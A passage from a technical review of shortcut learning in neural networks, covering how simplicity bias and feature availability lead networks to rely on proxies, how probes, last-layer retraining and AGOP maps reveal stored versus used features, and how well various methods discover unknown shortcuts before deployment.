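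The theorem also requires the minority share to shrink faster than 1/log d, because the proof relies on the proxy growing until the margin reaches about log log d. At that margin, a majority example's influence is about 1/log d, so a larger minority share would stop the growth earlier. If d is 27,648, the number of values in a small photograph, 1/log d is about 10%. The theorem describes only what happens as d increases without limit, so this 10% is not a threshold for real networks.

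### A minority share that stays fixed

In most datasets, the minority share does not shrink as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence about this case from simulations with 100 inputs. With λ = 0.1 and ten neurons, the true rule stayed suppressed. With a large enough minority share, the proxy weights grew and then shrank, and several neurons learned the true rule at around step 500. Larger networks eventually classified both groups perfectly, although the proxy never disappeared from their weights.

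They also analyze an idealized single neuron. If the proxy has reached its balance point and the weight on the true rule starts at a small value s, the true rule overtakes the proxy after a time of about

log(√m/s) / (2λ(1 − λ)m), where m = log((1 − λ)/λ).

Time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. With s = 0.001, the formula gives times of about 18 for a minority share of 10%, 84 for 1% and 571 for 0.1%. In this simplified case, even a tiny minority group is eventually enough for the true rule to prevail over the shortcut, but if training stops earlier, the network will still rely on the shortcut.

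*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a related account of how the preference for a shortcut depends on the amount of data. It treats learning as compression, where the best rule minimizes the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to describe the labels given the rule. Suppose the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but makes no errors. If the shortcut is wrong on 1% of the examples, correcting it takes about 0.08 bits per example, so the intended rule becomes the better choice after about 12,400 examples. If the shortcut is wrong on 10%, this happens after about 2,100 examples. If it is never wrong, the shortcut remains the better choice regardless of the amount of data. On a partly synthetic benchmark, the networks moved from simple to complex features in the order that the theory predicts.

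This is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Shah and colleagues, in which networks kept relying on a feature that was 95% accurate even though the training set was large enough to learn a perfect one. The best compressor might have switched to the perfect feature, but gradient descent did not find it.

### Proxies of different complexity

The XOR task makes the proxy much simpler than the true rule. Qiu and colleagues vary this difference. In one set of tasks, the label is the product of c signs and the proxy is the product of s other signs. Ignoring constants, their formulas for the start of training make the push toward the proxy larger than the push toward the label's own inputs by a factor of

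(1 − 2λ)n^((c − s)/2),

where n is the total number of inputs. If the two products are equally long, the factor is 1 − 2λ, which is less than 1, so the intended feature has the advantage. If the proxy is two signs shorter and there are 100 inputs, the factor is 100(1 − 2λ). The proxy then gets the larger push even if it agrees with the label only slightly more than half the time. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a similar condition in another model: the network learns the proxy faster at first if its strength, reduced by a factor for imperfect correlation, exceeds that of the intended feature.

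In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, simpler proxies delayed learning of the intended feature more, and even a proxy nearly as complex as the intended feature caused some delay. The strength of the correlation between proxy and label had little effect until it passed a threshold, beyond which the delay rose sharply. With unlimited fresh data, the network eventually learned the intended feature perfectly, even when the proxy agreed with the label in 99% of examples. When data was limited, the delay worsened final performance.

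When both features were staircases, the sums of products that a network learns one input at a time, the network learned parts of the proxy and parts of the intended feature during the same period. Some methods for correcting shortcuts assume that an early network has learned only the proxy, and use its mistakes to find the minority group. On these data, the overlap between the group they found and the real one was below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qiu and colleagues point out that common benchmarks have proxies much simpler than their intended features, so success on them may not carry over to cases where the two are closer in complexity.

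*Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) varied the difficulty of the intended task while keeping the network's size fixed, and found that the network relied more on the proxy as the task got harder. When the task was easy, even a strong correlation between the features did not produce a shortcut.

### Availability against predictive strength

A feature can be easy to learn for reasons other than having a simple formula. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data with two hidden features and varied each feature's availability by scaling its contribution to the input. Because even the statistically optimal classifier gives a useful proxy some weight, they measured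 each network's excess reliance on the proxy by comparing the network with that classifier.

When two features were each right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. For example, they relied excessively on a proxy that was right 85% of the time when its contribution was 64 times larger. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and relatively weak in linear ones.

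According to one theorem, a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer is more sensitive to the feature with the larger aμ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero before scaling. By this rule, the network is more sensitive to a proxy that is right 85% of the time than to an intended feature that is right 90% of the time if the proxy's scale is more than about 24% larger. The proof uses several approximations, and the two sensitivities first differ in a ninth derivative, so the theorem gives little information about the size of the difference.

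Availability also matters in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colors predicted the label, and an 18-layer image network relied more on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. On Waterbirds, making the background more predictive lowered accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds far more than it would for an optimal classifier. Accuracy on these birds improved when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's color.

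Large size in the input can make training favor a proxy but also lower the proxy's rank when features are ranked by the AGOP. This happens because the AGOP depends on the scale of the inputs. If a proxy is 64 times larger in the input than the intended feature and affects the output equally, its AGOP entry is 4,096 times smaller. A background that covers many pixels also has small entries, because each pixel needs to contribute only a little. Standardizing each pixel does not correct for the number of pixels a feature covers.

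Availability and predictivity are not fully separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability differently, using the trained model, and found that it rose with the correlation between the proxy and the label. On Waterbirds, the measure also missed a shortcut when the network learned another one sooner, so finding one simple proxy does not rule out others.

### When the intended feature is the simple one

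These mechanisms work the same way whichever feature the designers want. If they had wanted the network in the XOR task to answer x₃, and −x₁x₂ had only agreed with it in 99% of the examples, the same early training would have produced the right rule, and simplicity bias would have kept the network from learning the more complicated proxy.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary stochastic gradient descent with the Muon optimizer, which learns features more evenly, on images of digits with an added pixel that predicts the label. Stochastic gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant feature, while Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

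*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) studied CLIP, a family of larger models that match images with text. It measured simplicity bias as the ratio of a model's sensitivity to gradual changes across a picture to its sensitivity to fine detail. When the models were changed to make their responses smoother, this ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42 in one model. After further training on particular tasks, models with a stronger bias tended to be more accurate on data that differed from the training data, so the simpler features were often more dependable in these tests. However, models with a weaker bias tended to be better at resisting deliberately misleading changes to the input.

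A proxy that is harder to learn than the intended feature can still affect what the network learns. If the intended feature predicts every label, the network soon fits the examples, and little error remains to drive further learning. But if some lesions are ambiguous, a subtle proxy can reduce the remaining errors, and the network may use it only for those lesions. Premise 3 does not cover this kind of proxy, which is predictive but not simple.

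## What the network stores but does not use

A network that bases its output on ink alone may still carry information about the lesion in its activations. Simplicity bias affects which features determine the output, but it need not erase the others. Anyone who searches a layer for features therefore needs to know whether the method finds all the features in the layer or only those that the output depends on.

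### Probes and gradients

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a layer's activations, leaving the network unchanged. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the activations. If the probe predicts well, the property is *decodable* from that layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying how networks work internally, classes decodability as correlational evidence rather than causal evidence about what the network computes.

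Suppose the last hidden layer of a melanoma network has two activations, a and b. The activation a is +1 when the lesion looks malignant and −1 when it doesn't, and b is +1 when there is ink and −1 when there is none. The output is f = 2b. A linear probe for whether the lesion looks malignant can give a weight of 1 to a and 0 to b, and it will always be right. But the output's gradient with respect to (a, b) is (0, 2) on every example, so the AGOP is diag(0, 4), and its entry for a is zero. If the output were f = a instead, the probe would be just as accurate, but the AGOP would be diag(1, 0).

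The two methods differ because a probe is trained with its own weights and labels, without using the network's output, while the AGOP's gradients are computed through the layers that follow.

A probe can even succeed when the layer lacks the feature. If the layer held only b, and a and b agreed in 99% of the examples, a probe for the lesion would be 99% accurate by detecting the ink. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, calls this *weak decodability*. *Strong decodability* means that the probe still works, without retraining, after someone changes the parts of the input that the feature depends on. The probe that detects ink would fail that test. Even strong decodability does not establish that the model uses the feature in its decisions.

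A feature can be present even when a probe fails to find it. A layer that holds x₂ and x₃ as separate activations contains everything needed to compute x₂x₃, but no linear probe for the product can be right on more than three of the four combinations of their values. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar case in language models, where a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear probes did.

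Removing a feature that a probe has found can help test whether the network uses it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a test in which Elazar and colleagues located a feature's direction with a probe, removed that direction from the activations and measured the change in the model's performance. In the network with f = 2b, removing a changes nothing and removing b makes every output zero. But the test can mislead if the probe finds the wrong direction. Suppose the probe's training data had no minority group, so that a and b were always equal. Training the probe from zero weights would then give a and b equal weights, and removing the direction (1, 1) would replace b with (b − a)/2. This is zero whenever a and b are equal, so the network's output would be zero on every majority example. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that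 the network uses the lesion, a.

Within one network, a probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to whether the activations it reads influence the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. These networks keep a separate list of activations, called a token, for each patch of the picture. In the middle layers, the tokens for the objects influenced the answer, although probes could read the count from them only weakly. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those tokens, but the tokens no longer influenced the answer.

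### Refitting the last layer

If a network has learned the intended feature but gives it too little weight, a new last layer should correct many of its mistakes. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this on four standard datasets in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They trained each network as usual, discarded its last layer, and fitted a new one by logistic regression on a small dataset in which all groups were equally common. Their main measure was *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group the network classifies worst.

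| Dataset | What the network predicts | Proxy | Worst-group accuracy, before and after | Average accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land bird or water bird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences are related | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
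| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The average fell because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the proxy helps. Refitting also worked when the original network had trained without any minority examples, raising worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 31.9% to 89.9%.

The Waterbirds networks were already using the bird to some extent. When Kirichenko and colleagues tested a network with its original last layer on the same birds against a plain gray background, worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 73.8% on ordinary pictures. The output for a full picture was also close to the sum of the outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. The network uses both features, as in the worked example f = 2x₁ + x₂x₃, and the AGOP would detect both.

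Another of their experiments is a more likely example of features that the network hardly uses. Each picture joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a second image, which determined the label. The second image was a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the 0 or 1 matched the label in every training picture, worst-group accuracy was 0%, but a new last layer distinguished 7s from 9s with about 99% accuracy.

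A new last layer can be accurate even when it uses features learned for an unrelated task, so the researchers also trained control networks on the 0s and 1s alone. With new last layers, these controls reached 92.5% accuracy for 7 and 9, 92.1% for coats and dresses, and 61.4% for cars and trucks. The networks trained on whole pictures did clearly better than the controls only for 7 and 9, so the refitted accuracy for clothes and vehicles is not evidence that the network had learned the intended feature. When the 0 or 1 was wrong in 1% or 5% of the training pictures, the networks trained on whole pictures did better than the controls on all three tasks.

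### When refitting fails

A new last layer can only use features the network already has. The image networks in the table had trained on ImageNet before they trained on Waterbirds. Without ImageNet training, refitting the last layer on Waterbirds reached a worst-group accuracy of only 53.9%, although it still reached 85.0% on CelebA, a much larger dataset. An ImageNet network with no Waterbirds training beyond a new last layer reached 88.7% on Waterbirds. Much of what refitting recovered on Waterbirds was therefore learned from ImageNet and kept through later training.

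In the XOR task, refitting would not recover the true rule at the stage LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem describes. Once a neuron's weight on x₃ exceeds all its other weights combined, x₃ alone determines whether the neuron is active. For a fixed x₃, every activation is then linear in the input, so no weighted sum of activations can classify x₁x₂ correctly.

Later work found similar limits on real data. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied the method to medical data and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group but remained susceptible to proxies. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) points out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. Selecting features from all the layers gave better worst-group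 accuracy. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that intermediate layers were less sensitive to changes in the data than the last hidden layer.

Refitting also generally helps only when its examples are better balanced between groups than the original training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both training and refitting. Some researchers had reported gains from refitting on examples as unbalanced as the training data, but Hill, LaBonte and colleagues concluded that those methods had rebalanced the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the original network got wrong. Refitting can therefore correct a known shortcut, but someone who doesn't know the proxy has no direct way to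 assemble the balanced set.

### Where the shortcut forms

Refitting separates the last layer from everything before it. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how each part of a network contributes to a shortcut. They divided image networks into six blocks of layers and trained them on clean data, in which the proxy did not predict the label, and on skewed data, in which it nearly always did. They then trained hybrids of the two:

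- To measure *encoding* of the proxy, they trained the early blocks on clean data and the later ones on skewed data. If this hybrid makes fewer errors than the fully skewed network, the skewed early blocks must have been helping the later ones to use the proxy.
- To measure *forgetting* of the intended feature, they trained the early blocks on skewed data and the later ones on clean data. If this hybrid makes more errors than the fully clean network, the early blocks have lost something that the later ones cannot recover.

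Both parts of a hybrid trained at the same time, so the later blocks could adapt as the earlier ones changed. By moving the boundary one block at a time, the researchers could assign each block a share of the extra error that skewed training caused. These are the shares for a small vision transformer that had already trained on ImageNet:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Last layer |
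|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding a digit in the corner of a photograph | 1.1% | 40.3% | 39.5% | 15.1% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| Encoding gender | 2.0% | 5.1% | 8.7% | 18.5% | 58.9% | 7.2% |
| Forgetting the object in the photograph | 0.6% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 5.2% | 11.0% | 80.6% |
| Forgetting hair color | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 10.9% | 84.7% |

In general, shallower blocks mostly encoded the proxy and deeper ones mostly forgot the intended feature. But the depth of encoding varied with the proxy. The network encoded the digit in early blocks and gender, which is harder to compute from pixels, in much later ones.

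The last layer's share of "forgetting" measures how much a differently trained last layer could recover, so the name is misleading. In the experiment with the digit, skewed training raised the error on clean pictures from 3.4% to 17.5%. By the shares in the table, training only the last layer on clean data would bring the error down to about 6.2%. Across the fine-tuned networks the researchers compared this way, the last layer accounted for 67% to 88% of forgetting. The features mostly survive, which fits the results of Kirichenko and colleagues, but some of the damage is in the earlier layers.

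No single block accounted for the shortcut, and the blocks' contributions were not additive. For one network with the digit proxy, keeping any one block clean reduced the extra error by 2% to 66%, and the six reductions summed to 144%. In another network, on the hair-color task, keeping the fifth block clean while the rest trained on skewed data raised the error from 21.3% to 32.5%.

This makes a reading from a single layer hard to interpret. An inspector examining only the transformer's early blocks might find the digit but would probably miss gender. The AGOP has an advantage over a probe because its slopes depend on all the later layers, including the weights of the last one. But the inspector can recognize gender in an early layer's AGOP only if some direction in that layer corresponds to it.

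Using the last hidden layer creates a different problem. The score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so the AGOP has a single nonzero eigenvalue whether the network relies on one feature or hundreds. If f = a + 2b, the eigenvector is (1, 2), which mixes the lesion with the ink. Finding one direction at this layer is therefore no evidence for premise 1, and the eigenvectors cannot separate the proxy from the intended feature. An inspector would need to compare several layers, including some before the features are combined into a score.

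### Training again without the top directions

Another way to find neglected features is to block the directions that a network used and train again, as Morwani and colleagues did with their second model. David Yunis's thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, does this in every layer over many rounds. After each round, Yunis typically takes the three input directions that each weight matrix W stretches most. These are the matrix's top *singular directions*, and also the top eigenvectors of the neural feature matrix WᵀW. The next network starts from new random weights, and every training step removes any component of its gradients and weights along the directions collected so far.

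The test pictures, from Shah and colleagues, join a digit to a photograph. One class always has a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to classify a picture. To test which half a four-layer network used, Yunis replaced one half with its counterpart from the other class. In the early rounds, replacing the digits caused errors on nearly every picture, and replacing the photographs had no effect. In the late rounds, replacing the photographs caused errors on more than 60% of the pictures, and replacing the digits caused far fewer. All the networks fitted the training pictures almost perfectly, but those from later rounds made more errors on new pictures.

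The digits remained useful through many removals. In the first network, the top two directions of the first layer were clear digit detectors. Later networks responded to finer and finer curves in the digits, and relied on the photographs only after the projection had removed most of the usable signal from the digits. The networks did not learn to use the photographs when Yunis instead treated the weights as one long vector and made each new update perpendicular to the old directions in that much larger space.

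Yunis also trained a linear probe to tell cars from trucks using the middle layers of five networks at a time. It was 65.1% accurate on networks from early rounds and 69.3% accurate, with a spread of 3.9 points, on networks from late rounds. The difference is small and uncertain, even though the networks' reliance on the photographs had changed dramatically. Judging by the control networks of Kirichenko and colleagues, the early accuracy may also have little to do with what those networks learned about vehicles in training.

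On a harder task, the projection gave no clear benefit. Yunis trained groups of networks on small ImageNet pictures, then used each group's combined activations to fit a linear classifier for the 100 classes of another dataset. Groups trained with the projection reached 30.4% accuracy, compared with 29.8% for groups that differed only in their random starting weights. Networks in the same group also had about as similar activations with the projection as without it.

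The likely explanation is that perpendicular directions can carry the same information. If an ink mark covers 100 pixels, one direction can add up the left 50 and another the right 50. These directions are perpendicular, but both detect the ink. Directly penalizing similar activations worked better than the projection and raised the accuracy to 35.7%.

The penalty did not help in language modeling, where Yunis trained small models on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. Several other methods, such as rewarding different predictions or giving more weight to words that earlier models got wrong, did not help either. The average loss was between 7.65 and 7.72 for all of them, compared with 7.68 for models that differed only in their starting weights. Yunis did not report testing the projection itself on language models.

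### What removal can prove

If a network's entire used subspace is removed at some layer and a new classifier fitted to the remaining activations is accurate, the layer carries information about the label that did not affect the original output. This is because, by definition, changes orthogonal to the used subspace cannot affect the output. Morwani and colleagues instead train a new model from scratch on what remains of the input. Its success shows only that the data contain such information, and the original network may never have computed the feature. Yunis's later networks also start from scratch, so the features they learn may be absent from the first network too.

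In practice, researchers remove only the leading directions. The original network may still use some of what remains, such as a feature that matters only on rare examples and therefore ranks low in the AGOP.

If a second classifier is accurate after the directions for ink are removed, it might be using rulers, or other directions that also carry the ink, as Yunis's networks did with the digits. If the second classifier fails, another feature may still have existed, because the removed directions may have carried the intended feature along with the proxy. In the network with f = a + 2b, removing the direction (1, 2) removes part of both a and b.

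A feature that doesn't affect the network's output can also start to affect it later. If a hospital refitted only the last layer of a melanoma network on its own patients, a previously unused ink feature could become decisive. The ink's entry in the original AGOP would have been zero, so the hospital would have to recompute the matrix for the refitted network.

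## Finding an unknown shortcut before deployment

People who inspect a network before it goes into use may want to confirm a shortcut, discover one, or certify that there is none. *Confirmation* means testing whether the network relies on a proxy that someone already suspects. The inspector must be able to name the proxy and add it to inputs or remove it, as the investigators did with ink in 2019. *Discovery* means finding a proxy that nobody suspects. The inspector has only the network and some inputs similar to the training data, and must know the task well enough to recognize an irrelevant property. *Certification* means showing that the network relies on no proxy. It requires either a complete account of what the network responds to or a guarantee that the search would have found any proxy that matters.

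Premise 4 is that someone can recognize the proxy without data from deployment. In many published successes, the researchers already knew the proxy or had planted it themselves, which makes recognizing it much easier.

### Digits and stars

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the AGOP to look for shortcuts in four image tasks. Their networks were fully connected, so every neuron in the first layer had a separate weight for each pixel value. They plotted the diagonals of the AGOP and of the first layer's neural feature matrix as images and inspected them.

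In one task, each image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, and either half was enough to identify the class. After the network trained on 50,000 of these images, its map highlighted mainly the digit. The AGOP and the neural feature matrix had a correlation of 0.85, lower than for the portrait networks. Another task used 1,000 photographs of planes and trucks with a star added in the upper left corner, gold for trucks and black for planes. The star fits in a box of 7 by 8 pixels, about 0.6% of the picture, but the map showed that the network relied only on the star.

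The evidence for both shortcuts is the AGOP map. The digit shortcut also has independent support, because Yunis later found that swapping the digits in similar images caused errors on nearly all of them. In both tasks, the researchers had built the images themselves, and the proxy always predicted the label and occupied the same pixels. The experiments therefore show that the AGOP can locate such a proxy, but they do not test whether an inspector would recognize an unfamiliar one.

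### A test score that rises with the shortcut

Some networks fit their training examples early but become accurate on new examples only much later, an effect called *grokking*. Radhakrishnan and colleagues produced a similar effect with 500 pictures of planes and 53 of trucks, using 80% of them for training. Each picture had a star in the corner whose color indicated the class. The network soon reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training pictures, but only about 80% on a test set of 800 planes and 800 trucks. With further training, its test accuracy rose to 99.38%, or about ten mistakes.

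Maps from different stages of training show that the network had come to rely on the star, which was also in the test pictures. A Recursive Feature Machine also came to rely on the star, and its test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100%.

The apparent late generalization was therefore the network learning a shortcut. A developer who kept the version with the best test score would have chosen the one that depended most on the star. The developer could have detected this from the AGOP but not from the test score, although someone would still have had to look at the map and know that a star in the corner has nothing to do with trucks.

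### Eyes and lipstick

The lipstick classifier from the opening section is the most informative of the four experiments because nobody planted the proxy. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained it on 40,000 portraits. (The figure caption gives the network five hidden layers, while the appendix gives it two, with five units each.) Set side by side, the results were:

| Test pictures | Accuracy | Change in percentage points |
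|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.79% | |
| One person's lips on every face | 87.13% | −3.66 |
| Eye region replaced, using the AGOP's diagonal as the mask | 63.57% | −27.22 |

If half the people in the test pictures wore lipstick, guessing would be right 50% of the time. Replacing the eyes would then have removed about two thirds of the network's advantage over guessing, while replacing the lips would have removed only 9%.

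The two replacements are not fully comparable, though, because anatomy determined the lip region, whereas the eye region consisted of the pixels to which this network was most sensitive. Any network, even one that looked only at lips, would do badly without its most influential pixels. It is surprising, however, that those pixels were around the eyes and that the lips mattered so little. Masks of equal area, including one on a neutral part of the face, would have made a fairer comparison. Accuracy is also a coarse measure because it changes only when an answer flips, so the network's score may have depended on the lips more than the 3.66-point loss in accuracy suggests.

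The map gives only a location, so it is also unclear what the network detected in the eyes. People who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up, so the proxy could be mascara or eyeliner, but it could also be eyebrow shape or another sign of the person's sex. Adding eyeliner to faces without lipstick would help to separate these explanations. If the classifier were meant to detect make-up in general rather than lipstick, eyeliner would be legitimate evidence, and the same map would be no cause for concern.

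The experiment did discover a shortcut, but under favorable conditions. The portraits are roughly aligned, so the eyes fall on nearly the same pixels in every picture, which suits both a fully connected network and an average over pixels.

### From a matrix to a finding

These experiments suggest a general procedure:

1. **Compute** the AGOP for a chosen output and layer, using inputs like the training data.
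2. **Decompose** it into eigenvectors and keep the leading ones.
3. **Name** the property that each direction responds to, for example by comparing the inputs that lie furthest along it in either sense.
4. **Intervene** by changing that property in real inputs, leaving the rest alone, and measure how the output changes.
5. **Compare** the effect with a control, such as an equally large change to another property, or the same change given to a network that never had the proxy in training.

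A computer can do the first two steps once someone has chosen the output, the layer, the units and the number of directions to keep. Naming is harder to automate. Janizek and colleagues partly automated it with a vocabulary, but someone still had to look at the pictures to see that "tattoo" stood for pen marks. An intervention also takes judgment, because a clumsy edit can introduce a new cue. Someone also has to decide whether the named property is a proxy. That depends on what the designers wanted, so it cannot be computed from the network.

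In the lipstick experiment, the researchers used the diagonal instead of eigenvectors, identified the region by eye, and used the lips as the control. For a proxy whose position varies between pictures, such as ink, the same procedure would have to start from a deeper layer, where the map is no longer a picture of a face or a mole.

### Other ways to search

Other detectors start from different evidence and have different requirements:

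| Method | What it needs besides the network | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| AGOP | Inputs like the training data | Ranked directions without names |
| Clustering of heat maps | Such inputs, and someone to interpret the clusters | Groups of pictures with similar maps |
| Detection early in training | Labels, access to training, and usually some minority examples | A set of suspicious examples |
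| Screening of the data | Labels and a list of measurable properties | Properties that predict the label |
| Proposing and editing | Labels, and language models to suggest and remove patterns | Named patterns with measured effects |
| Comparison with reference networks | Many other networks, with and without shortcuts | A warning that may not name the proxy |

A shortcut that affects only a few pictures can form its own cluster, but it may disappear in an average such as the AGOP. The best-known clustering method for this is Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which makes a heat map for each picture and groups similar maps. If a network judged some portraits by the mouth and others by a watermark, the maps would ideally form two clusters.

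*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy on nine versions of five image tasks. Most versions had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and some minority groups had only eight training examples and two validation examples. Ordinary validation did not reveal the reliance on shortcuts. On tissue images from two hospitals, where color indicated the hospital, one network reached 99.0% accuracy in validation but 55.3% on a test set with groups of equal size.

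SpRAy produced usable group labels for five of the nine versions. It failed on both versions of a task that linked hair color to gender, on one version of a task about smiling, and on one version of the tissue task. Delzer and Bender knew the proxy in every case, and some of the successes still took extensive tuning. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have gotten the same results, so the success rate is probably lower when the shortcut is unknown.

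*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) also clusters maps, but uses two extra networks. One is trained for the same task on data balanced for a sensitive attribute, and the other predicts the attribute itself. After removing the part that the balanced network explains, the method compares the audited network's map with the attribute network's map and treats the regions where they still agree as suspect. This can reveal several patterns that one average map would blur together. But the inspector has to name the attribute before training the extra networks, so the method can only locate a proxy that the inspector already suspects.

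Detection early in training assumes that the network learns the proxy first, so that its early mistakes point to the minority group. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of this approach. One trains an auxiliary network to pick out the examples a shortcut solves, and the other clusters examples early in training. Either way, someone still has to work out what the examples have in common. This approach would fail in the late-generalization experiment, because the network fitted nearly all its training pictures before it relied on the star. The star also predicted every label, so there was no minority group to misclassify.

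Wang and colleagues screen the data instead of the network. Their tool, BiasSeeker, ranks the fields in encrypted internet traffic by how strongly each depends on the label. Specialists then judge which of the top fields have no legitimate connection with the label. For example, a timestamp may identify an app in one dataset but fail to do so once the timestamps are randomized. Wang and colleagues argue that a shortcut must depend on the label and should therefore rank near the top. But a shortcut with a weak dependence could rank low, and the ranking could completely miss a combination of fields, as it would with x₂ and x₃ in the worked example.

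### Naming the candidates first

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) name possible shortcuts first, then measure whether a text classifier uses them. A language model reads unlabeled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. The researchers keep a pattern if it predicts a label in one part of the data and again in another. They then check whether the network predicts that label too often on examples where the pattern is present but that label is wrong. Finally, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and the researchers measure how far the network's probability for the label falls.

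They applied this method to networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Ten patterns passed the statistical tests, and the interventions confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Both are widely used language networks. One pattern had "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of its label by about ten in the data, but neither network measurably relied on it, so a search of the data alone would have wrongly flagged it as a shortcut they used.

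Two tests partly measure the method's reliability. In a dataset of online comments labeled as toxic or not, the method's patterns included terms for six of the eight demographic groups that human annotators had marked, but missed "male" and "female". A simpler search for single words associated with the label found none of the eight. To test for false alarms, Ravuru and Srivastava used reviews labeled by sentiment, where the predictive words are legitimate evidence. The method flagged none of the 13 patterns they could test. This test is easier to pass than it looks, because the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so a rewritten review still had other words that expressed it. The false alarm rate for irrelevant but harmless patterns remains unknown.

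The method doesn't require the user to suspect the proxy, so it comes closer to discovery than most of the alternatives. However, researchers had published several of the sentence-pair shortcuts years earlier, and the language model that proposed the patterns may have learned about them from its training data. The method also can't find a shortcut that can't be written as a short test on the text, such as one based on style or topic. Because an edit often removes several patterns together, the measured effect can overstate each pattern's contribution.

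### When people do not know what to look for

A blind test comes closest to the situation in premise 4. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. As a proxy for one class, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to its pictures. They counted a network as relying on the proxy if adding it to other pictures made the network assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as clean if the figure was below 10% for every proxy.

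The researchers then compared the networks' heat maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the planted proxy, on a scale where 1 means identical. For plain gradients and the hospital tag, the results were:

| Task | Map from a network that uses the tag | Map from a clean network |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The tag stood out on the maps even when the network ignored it, and for dogs the clean network's map was closer to the ideal one. An inspector who trusted such a map would raise many false alarms. Even someone who knew about the blurred background would find it hard to detect.

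Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The answers ranged from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible proxies and others did not. The medians were:

| Explanation shown | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning | Clean network, no warning | Clean network, warning |
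|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Sensitivity to named concepts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people who had not been warned about the shortcut less confident in the network, but no group of them clearly rejected it. The only median rating below 3 came from people who had been warned and saw the network's sensitivity to named concepts, so they were confirming a shortcut they already knew to look for.

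This study did not test the AGOP. An AGOP audit can use the training pictures, including ones that contain the proxy, and averaging over many gradients should reduce noise. But the AGOP's diagonal averages the squares of the same kind of gradient that highlighted the tag in clean networks, and averaging would not remove an error that occurs in most of the maps. A blind study of the AGOP would need both clean networks and networks with shortcuts, and inspectors who did not know which they had.

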